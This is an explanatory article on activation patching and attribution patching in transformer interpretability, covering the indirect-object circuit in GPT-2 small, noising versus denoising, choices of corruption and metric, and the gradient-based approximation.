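# Activation patching and attribution patching at the node level: what they measure, where they fail, and why circuit analysis moved to edges

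## The model as a graph, and the task used to test the methods

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithm a trained neural network uses to produce its outputs, by studying its weights and internal activations. A basic goal is localisation, which means finding the internal components that a particular behaviour depends on. Activation patching is a standard tool for this. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces one internal activation with the value it had on a different input, and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching uses a single gradient to estimate the result for every component at once.

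Both methods require a behaviour to study and a way to divide the network into components. For language models, the transformer architecture supplies the components. For the behaviour, researchers have repeatedly used one small grammatical task in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

### A transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. These scores are called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) describes GPT-2 small as having 117 million parameters in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads followed by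 a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons.

The layers communicate through the residual stream. At each token position the model keeps a vector, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, which starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position. Every head and every MLP computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The literature calls these two steps reading and writing. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. As Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes it out, the stream that layer ℓ receives at position *i* is exactly

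$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i),$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position *i* and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the vector that component *c* added there. A head in the first layer therefore contributes a term directly to the input of the last layer. No layer in between has to pass it on.

Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It takes the dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at each position *j* ≤ *i*, and a softmax turns these products into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head averages the values with these weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and a fourth matrix maps the average to the output that the head adds to the stream at *i*. The queries and keys determine which positions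 the information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine what is added at *i*. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, which is why it makes sense to treat each head as a unit.

An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum *a* of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function *g*, and adds *g(a)* times a fixed vector back to the stream. In GPT-2 the function is GELU, which is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to *a* for strongly positive ones. Before each attention layer and each MLP, a layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream vector's entries, divides by their spread and applies a learned linear map. The terms in the stream add up exactly, but because of this division, the scale at which a later component receives any one of them depends on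 all the others.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the model's components, and an edge runs from one node to another whenever the output of the first is a direct input to the second. The experimenter chooses how finely to divide the model into nodes. A node can be a whole layer, a single neuron at a single token position, or the query of one head at a single token position.

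The residual stream gives nearly every node an edge to every later node, so edges soon outnumber nodes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small when the nodes are heads, MLPs, the input and the output. Of these, 28,512 run between two attention heads, because an earlier head can feed the query, key or value of a later one, and each counts as a separate edge. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a separate copy of every node at every token position, and counts roughly 590,000 edges for a prompt of one short sentence and more than 25 million for Llama-3-8B.

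A circuit is a subgraph, a set of nodes and edges, claimed to be responsible for a particular behaviour. Testing such a claim requires a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. The gradient of the metric at a node is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to the numbers in that node's activation. Each derivative is the rate at which the metric would change if that number moved slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the gradients at all nodes in one backward pass. Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are with respect to activations, as Nanda stresses in *Attribution Patching*.

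### The indirect-object task

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" is "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, "John", appears twice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts for it from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time.

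That comparison involves only two words. The average probability of the correct name was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task and the model, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The task is attractive more for its simplicity than for the model's skill at it. The answer is one token, and a short procedure finds it: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

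Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does something close to this with 26 of its 144 heads, which they sorted into seven groups. They worked backwards from the logits, mostly with path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes a node's output only along chosen paths. In the table, a head's name gives its layer and then its number within the layer, both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Role in the example |
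|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | Copy information about the preceding token, the first "John", to the position of "and" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Find "and" by means of the copied information and give a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Carry the signal into the queries of the name movers, which reduces their attention to "John" |
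| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Take over the name movers' work when an experimenter disables them |

The evidence is stronger for some of these roles than for others. The name movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through the value and output matrices of these heads, the same name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The purpose of the negative name movers is much less clear, though Wang and colleagues speculated that they hedge against confident mistakes. The eight backup heads are a mixed group, and only four of them closely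 resemble name movers. Wang and colleagues selected them by disabling the three name movers and applying a threshold to each head's effect.

The four S-inhibition heads carry information about which name is repeated and where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Reversing the position information lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing only the name information lowered it to 1.77. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

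The circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside it was replaced by average activations. But a search for weak spots found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference. The study also left the MLPs aside. Removing any single MLP after the first did the model little harm, but removing all of them left it unable to do the task.

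*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls the circuit the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model. It is the most common benchmark for methods that locate components. Missing a head on the list is usually evidence against a method, because most of those heads have independent support, but a method that picks out a head or an MLP not on the list may well be right.

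### Two ways to corrupt the prompt

Patching compares a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, which changes the detail under study. Two corruptions of the indirect-object prompt are common in the literature, and they reveal different parts of the circuit.

One corrupted prompt swaps the repeated name. Nanda pairs the clean prompt with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", which differs by one token and has the right answer "John". Both prompts are ordinary examples of the task that contain a repeated name and call for a name at the end, so the components that handle these shared features have no difference to respond to. The logit difference changes sign. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this kind of corruption, which they call symmetric token replacement, because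 the model still behaves normally on the corrupted prompt.

The other corruption replaces the names so that none repeats, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave the bag to". Wang and colleagues call the collection of such prompts p_ABC. The sentence is still grammatical, but it has no duplicate name to detect and no single correct answer. Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in it, so this corruption pushes the logit difference towards zero instead of reversing it.

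The choice of prompt determines whether patching can detect the previous-token heads. These heads act at "and", which comes before the swapped token. A position in GPT-2 receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations at "and" are identical in the clean and swapped prompts, and exchanging them has no effect. With three new names, the activations differ, so patching the heads can have an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar contrast for the induction heads when they ranked all 144 heads by the effect of patching. None of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 with the swap, but head 5.5 ranked second with p_ABC.

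In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list several corruptions that lie between these two. One keeps "John and Mary" in the first clause but makes "Alice" the giver, which removes the repetition and leaves both candidate names in place. They recommend small changes for exploring what a component tracks, and a wider range of changes for confirming that a proposed circuit is complete. A known head may therefore score low because the two prompts do not differ in anything it responds to, rather than because the method is wrong.

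### Where the method and its names come from

The reasoning behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of ideas from epidemiology and statistics about how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates it with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin has its own influence on the disease. To isolate the route through aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken under treatment. If *x* stands for treatment, *x\** for no treatment, *Y* for the outcome and *Z* for the aspirin taken, this natural indirect effect is

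$$E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}].$$

The natural direct effect is the effect of giving the drug while holding aspirin at its untreated level. James Robins and Sander Greenland had already analysed such effects in 1992. They noted that these effects are hard to measure in practice, because knowing what a patient would have done under the other condition requires observing the same patient twice.

A neural network removes the obstacle, because an experimenter can run the same prompt under any number of interventions. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this to study gender bias in GPT-2 and other language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% for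 "he" and 2.4% for "she". They then kept the original sentence, gave one component the activation it had under the edited sentence, and measured how much the ratio of the two probabilities changed. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace earlier interventions on individual neurons back to 2017 and 2018, but credit the work of Vig and colleagues with making the approach widely known.

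The term "indirect effect" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In mediation analysis, the cause is the edit to the prompt, so the change that passes through one node is an indirect effect *of the prompt*. Circuit researchers also refer to the effects *of a node*, which include a direct effect on the output and an indirect effect through later nodes. When an experimenter changes a node and lets the rest of the model run, the result includes both, so the prompt's indirect effect through a node is the node's own total effect.

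Two other lines of work arrived at nearly the same operation. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, intervened on a model based on BERT, an earlier transformer, to test whether it had learned a specific algorithm for handling negation. This work led to the interchange intervention, which swaps an internal activation between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To find where a model recalls facts, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject, restored clean activations, and checked whether the correct answer returned. They called this causal tracing.

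Heimersheim and Nanda treat activation patching, interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as names for one technique. Some writers distinguish between them. Nanda uses "causal tracing" for putting clean activations into a corrupted run, "resample ablation" for putting corrupted activations into a clean run, and "activation patching" for both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the name "causal tracing" because it can also refer specifically to the version with random noise.

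## Activation patching: measuring the effect of one node

Whatever name researchers give the technique, it produces one number for each node. Let *L* be the metric and *M*(clean) the model's output on the clean prompt. The node effect of *n* is

$$I(n) = L\big(M(\text{clean} \mid n \leftarrow n(\text{corrupted}))\big) - L\big(M(\text{clean})\big),$$

where $n \leftarrow n(\text{corrupted})$ means that the experimenter sets *n* to the activation it had on the corrupted prompt. If the metric is the logit difference, a node that helps the model has a negative effect, because replacing its activation lowers the metric. Sign conventions vary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract the patched value from the clean one, so the same node gets a positive score.

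Adapted from the outline that Heimersheim and Nanda give, the procedure is:

1. Choose a clean and a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save (cache) the activations of the nodes under study.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric.
4. Run the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches node *n*, overwrite its activation with the cached one and let the rest of the model continue.
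5. Record the metric and subtract the value from step 3.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each node, and average over many prompt pairs.

Every later component that reads from *n* recomputes its output, so the node effect is a total effect.

Activation patching requires one patched run of the model per node for each prompt pair. Patching the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small takes 156 runs. Patching them separately at each of the 14 token positions in the "John and Mary" prompt takes 2,184, and patching each of the model's 36,864 neurons at every position takes more than half a million. Attribution patching was developed to avoid running the model separately for each node.

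Researchers often divide the effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted metrics, so that 0 means no change and 1 means the patch moves the metric all the way from one run's value to the other's. The result depends on the corruption. Suppose patching a head lowers the average logit difference from 3.56 to 2.56. Corrupting the prompts by swapping the repeated name gives an average of about −3.56, so the drop of 1 is 14% of the gap. If corrupting them with three new names gives an average of about zero, the same drop is 28% of the gap.

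The order of averaging also affects the result. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the percentage of GPT-2 small's logit difference that the indirect-object circuit retains on its own. The result was substantially higher when they computed the percentage for each prompt and then averaged than when they averaged the logit differences first. On a few prompts the percentage reached the tens of thousands, which can happen when the denominator is close to zero.

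### Noising and denoising

The formula for *I(n)* describes noising, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, and its effect is

$$L\big(M(\text{corrupted} \mid n \leftarrow n(\text{clean}))\big) - L\big(M(\text{corrupted})\big).$$

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that these two measurements can disagree completely, so one is not just the other with the sign reversed. Let *A* and *B* be two nodes that equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let the output *Y* depend on both. The table gives the size of the change in *Y* from patching *A* alone.

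| Output | Clean run | After noising *A* | Change | Corrupted run | After denoising *A* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Y* = *A* and *B* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Y* = *A* or *B* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Y* = *A* + *B* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Corrupting *A* and restoring *A* give the same measured effect only when the two nodes' contributions to *Y* add. If *Y* requires both nodes, corrupting *A* destroys the output, but restoring *A* does nothing because *B* is still 0. If either node is enough, restoring *A* recovers the full output, but corrupting *A* does nothing because *B* still supplies the signal.

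The patched runs can be identical. Noising *A* and denoising *B* both leave *A* at 0 and *B* at 1. The measurements differ because noising compares this mixed state with the clean run, and denoising compares it with the corrupted run.

The "or" case is an old problem for theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one at a time identifies no cause. Mueller recommends that researchers both remove activations and insert them. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Mueller thought that contributions more often add up, in which case each one has a measurable effect.

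Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three patterns in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, using edges instead of nodes. They classed an edge as "and" if only noising selected it, "or" if only denoising did, and additive if both did. Then they removed one or two edges leading into the same node. Removing one "and" edge did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one "or" edge did little damage, and removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one.

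The result for single "or" edges is weak confirmation, because noising had already failed to select those edges. The sources of the edges are better evidence. The "or" edges into a node came almost exclusively from components with the same role in the known circuit, as one would expect of interchangeable parts, while the "and" edges typically came from components with different roles. The classification depends on the two searches selecting similar numbers of edges. If one selects far more, some additive edges are misclassified.

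How much the choice of direction matters depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by noising and again by denoising. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings correlated at 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the repeated name and 0.509 when they used three new names. With three new names in GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same family, it was only 0.15. They attribute the gap to interaction, meaning that one node's effect depends on the state of the others. Circuit studies now use noising by default, so a ranking from such a study could look quite different with denoising.

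### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as testing whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as testing whether it is sufficient to restore it. In this narrow sense, a node is necessary if giving that node alone its corrupted value degrades the behaviour in an otherwise clean run. It is sufficient if its clean value alone restores the behaviour in an otherwise corrupted run. Neither *A* nor *B* is necessary in the "or" circuit, although the behaviour fails when both are corrupted.

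*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is stricter, arguing that patching shows only that changing a set of components is enough to change the output on average. To call the set necessary, a researcher must make a claim about what would have happened on a specific input and specify what stays fixed. The paper still endorses patching in both directions as a practical step towards such a claim.

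Interpreting a published score requires knowing the patching direction and the scale. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) scores denoising and noising on the same scale, where 1 means the patched run behaves like the clean run and 0 means it behaves like the corrupted run. A high denoising score therefore indicates that a component is sufficient, while a low noising score indicates that it is necessary.

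A sufficient set of nodes can leave out much of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising reveals the whole circuit, which consists of the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron. Denoising one node at a time reveals only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the results of everything before it. Restoring the head alone is not enough, since the neuron also depends on "Peace".

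Heimersheim and Nanda call such a set a cross-section of the circuit. It has to intercept every route by which the difference between the prompts reaches the output, but it can omit everything upstream. In the extreme case, restoring the final residual stream at the last position always restores the prediction without showing how the model made it. A sufficient set of connections can also omit part of the circuit. In the "Nobel" circuit, restoring the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to recover the behaviour. To preserve the behaviour while corrupting everything else, an experimenter must also leave the connection from the head to the neuron clean.

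### Noise or replacement tokens

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda carried out the first systematic study of how much the details of patching matter. They tested only denoising, on models with up to six billion parameters. Among other things, they compared the Gaussian noise that Meng and colleagues added to embeddings with token replacement, which might replace "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" in a factual prompt.

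Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts. Meng and colleagues had located factual recall in the early and middle MLPs, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time at that token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with token replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

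However, token replacement sometimes gives more concentrated results than noise. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, its results were up to four times as concentrated on addition and subtraction. The two methods nearly agreed on multiplication.

One study patched the output of each head in GPT-2 small over 500 prompts from the indirect-object task, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. A positive effect here means restoring the head helps.

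| Corruption | Metric | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise on second "John" | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise on second "John" | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
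| New names for first "John" and "Mary" | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| New names for first "John" and "Mary" | Probability | 9.9 | none |

Every head in the table belongs to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but each row lists far fewer than 26. Head 0.10 has the wrong sign when the corruption is noise and the metric is probability. It appears to do harm there, although it helps the model notice the repeated name.

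Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states unlike anything in its training. On clean prompts, the name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement kept this pattern with the names exchanged, while noise split the attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the logit difference after token replacement (1.04 on the normalised scale) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

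The results diverged further on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. With the logit difference as the metric, token replacement detected five heads, while noise detected three of those and five others. Zhang and Nanda prefer token replacement because of such results. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can sometimes recover the correct answer despite the corruption.

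*Optimal ablation for interpretability* later compared adding noise to the subject's embeddings against replacing them with a constant fitted by gradient descent. In GPT-2 XL, restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and up to 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the averages were 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise gave the less sharply localised result here, although it gave the sharper peak in Zhang and Nanda's experiment on MLPs. The constant was fitted to maximise the same recovery that the study then measured on separate prompts. This favours high peaks but cannot easily explain the low values elsewhere.

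The same study also compared replacement values for single heads and MLPs on the indirect-object task. Its reference was the ranking from prompts with three new names. Replacing activations with zeros gave a ranking that correlated at 0.590 with the reference, compared with 0.825 for average activations and 0.907 for fitted constants. Researchers who replace activations with zeros may therefore reach different conclusions from those who use matched prompts, even on the same model and task.

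### Logit difference or probability

Head 11.10, a negative name mover, is missing from the second row of Zhang and Nanda's results because a probability cannot fall below zero. After the swap, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no head could score lower than −0.03 on average. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which did not reach the detection threshold of −0.027. When Zhang and Nanda used three new names, the starting probability was 0.0005. They could not detect either negative name mover using probability, but they still detected both using the logit difference.

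Some researchers still use probability. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), for example, scores attention heads by how much they raise the probability of the correct word in a corrupted run. This score works for finding heads that promote the answer, but if the corrupted run already gives the answer a low probability, a head that suppresses it can lower that probability only slightly.

The metric can also change where a computation appears to happen. In Zhang and Nanda's factual recall experiments with token replacement, the summed effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise instead of token replacement, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. The hypothesis that facts are recalled at the last subject token therefore looks much stronger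 with probability than with logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda argue for the logit difference because components add vectors to the residual stream and, apart from layer normalisation, the logit difference is a linear function of the final stream. A component that adds 2 to a logit makes the same contribution whatever the other components do, but the resulting rise in probability may be 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is also unaffected by any component that raises both names' logits equally, such as one that only predicts that a name comes next.

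A weakness of the logit difference is that it can rise either because the right answer gains or because the wrong one loses. In a corrupted run with the names swapped, it averages about −3.56. A patch that just breaks the model and makes the two names equally likely moves it to zero, halfway to the clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the individual answers too.

Heimersheim and Nanda also discuss alternatives to the logit difference. The log probability of the correct answer works well until that answer becomes the model's top guess, after which it hardly rises. Accuracy can make one component seem responsible for the entire effect because it happened to push the answer over a threshold. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares whole probability distributions, so it reflects every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda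 recommend using a range of metrics, since adding more takes little compute, and they trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

### Single layers or windows of layers

Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring layers at once, which makes an effect easier to see but harder to assign to a single layer. Zhang and Nanda tested whether the joint effect equalled the sum of the single-layer effects. In GPT-2 XL, using noise corruption and the probability metric as in the original work, they patched each MLP separately at the last subject token and added up the effects within each window. The peak from joint patching was 1.40 times the peak of these sums for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

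We would expect this excess if some layers stand in an "and" relation, since denoising them one at a time misses what they do together. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the layers may jointly perform a computation that none can perform alone, or that restoring all of them may stop corrupted information from passing through the window. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. A high score for a window is evidence about the group of layers, and the layer at its centre may contribute very little.

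### What the two prompts have in common

Patching cannot detect a node that has the same activation on both prompts, however much the model depends on it. For example, it misses the previous-token heads when the experimenter swaps the repeated name. Heimersheim and Nanda give another example, comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate components that distinguish the two people, but not components that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country, because these do the same thing on both prompts.

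This is often an advantage, because it keeps the general machinery for grammar and vocabulary out of the results. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in" to show how the experimenter can choose what to vary. The experimenter can patch from the same sentence in Italian to look for the representation of the language, or from "The Louvre is in" to look for that of the landmark.

The choice of corruption also affects which heads patching detects. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they detected only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the two names in the first clause, they detected all three with the logit difference, but none of the S-inhibition heads. This is probably because restoring the S-inhibition heads cannot direct the name movers to "Mary" if "Mary" is no longer in the prompt.

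Recent studies vary the corruption deliberately. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) starts from "The number of a's in apple is" and changes the word, the letter or both. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) swaps either the symbol or the content of the correct option in multiple-choice questions. It notes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. The model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries information about token positions, which the algorithm needs but which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's signal with zeros destroys this information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit, but patching from another input leaves the information intact, so the edge is excluded. They conclude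 that the correct answer depends on whether the researcher considers finding the position part of the task.

A node effect therefore depends on the model, the metric and the prompt pair or distribution of pairs used to measure it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it does not support claims about behaviour outside that distribution. Even within the distribution, an average can hide wide variation. When Miller and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit prompt by prompt, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit also consistently scored higher on sentences that named the subject first than on sentences that named the indirect object first, although the task is the same.

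### Exploring a model and confirming a circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of patching and give different advice for each. In exploratory work, the researcher patches nodes one at a time to find which ones might matter. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units, such as the residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to heads or neurons, and finally to individual connections. They prefer small prompt changes for exploration, which also compensate for the tendency of denoising to detect too little and noising too much. A continuous metric is important at this stage because most components contribute only partially.

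Confirmatory work starts from a proposed circuit. The researcher noises everything outside it at once and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour. The wider range of prompts matters here because the circuit could lack a component that the prompts never test, with no visible drop in performance. Accuracy becomes a reasonable metric because the test is whether the circuit can do the task. Miller and colleagues explain why noising the rest is a stricter test than restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. If the restored nodes can influence components outside the circuit, part of the clean signal may reach the output through them.

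A circuit can pass the test without being the smallest one possible, so researchers have to weigh performance against size. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by a circuit that recovers 80% of performance with 1% of the components than by one that recovers 90% with 10%. A high score may also be misleading if the circuit omits components that hurt performance, because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones could appear to recover full performance.

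The score for a whole circuit is as sensitive to method as the score for a single node. Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported that 87% of the logit difference remained. The figure rose when they ablated edges instead of nodes, and fell when they used activations from individual prompts instead of averages or when they ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two the same, so differences between published circuits may come from the measurements as well as the models.

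## Attribution patching: estimating every node effect from one gradient

Running a large model once per node takes too much compute when researchers divide it into very small nodes. Kramár and colleagues give the example of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. If every neuron at every token position is a node, a 1,024-token prompt has about 2.7 billion nodes. Measuring all their effects would take that many runs for one prompt pair, and about 270 billion to average over 100 pairs.

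Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from a single gradient. Nanda developed it at the AI company Anthropic in early 2022, after his colleague Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. The reasoning is that swapping one activation between two similar prompts changes the model's computation only slightly, so the rate at which the metric responds to a tiny change in the activation should predict its response to the whole swap.

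### The estimate as a straight line

Keep the clean prompt fixed and let the activation *a* of node *n* take any value, with all later components recomputing their outputs. The metric is then a function of *a*:

$$f(a) = L\big(M(\text{clean} \mid n \leftarrow a)\big).$$

With *a* = *n*(clean) this is the ordinary clean run, and with *a* = *n*(corrupted) it is the patched run. The node effect is the difference between the two values of *f*. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates *f* by a straight line that has the same value and slope as *f* at the starting point:

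$$f(n(\text{corrupted})) \approx f(n(\text{clean})) + \big(n(\text{corrupted}) - n(\text{clean})\big) \cdot \nabla f(n(\text{clean})).$$

Subtracting the clean value from both sides leaves the attribution score:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(\text{corrupted}) - n(\text{clean})\big) \cdot \nabla_n L\big(M(\text{clean})\big).$$

Attribution patching estimates a node's effect by multiplying the change in each number of its activation by the metric's derivative with respect to that number, then adding up the products.

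Backpropagation computes the gradient through every later component, so the gradient includes the node's indirect effects as well as its direct effect. The score therefore estimates the total effect, which activation patching also measures. The estimate is exact if the metric is linear in the activation between the two values. If the metric curves, most of the error comes from a second-order term, according to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026).

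Suppose a node's activation is (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) on the corrupted one. Suppose also that the prompts differ in nothing else that matters, so on both prompts the rest of the model turns the activation into the metric $f(a_1, a_2) = a_1^2 + a_2$. The metric is 5 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, and its gradient is $(2a_1, 1)$.

| | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
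| Run that receives the patch | Clean | Corrupted |
| Gradient in that run | (4, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Change in activation | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Attribution score | −4 + 1 = −3 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Measured effect | 3 − 5 = −2 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

The estimate for the second number is exact in both directions because the metric depends on it linearly. The error comes from the first number, where the metric's slope is 4 at the clean value and 2 at the corrupted value. One estimate is therefore too large and the other too small, although the measured effect has the same size in both directions.

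The gradient must come from the run that receives the patch, but papers differ on which run that is. Nanda patches clean activations into the corrupted run, so he takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. Kramár and colleagues patch corrupted activations into the clean run, so they take it on the clean prompt. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate components, uses the clean prompt, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses a variant of the formula, takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. *MIB* also subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one, which reverses the sign and gives helpful nodes positive scores.

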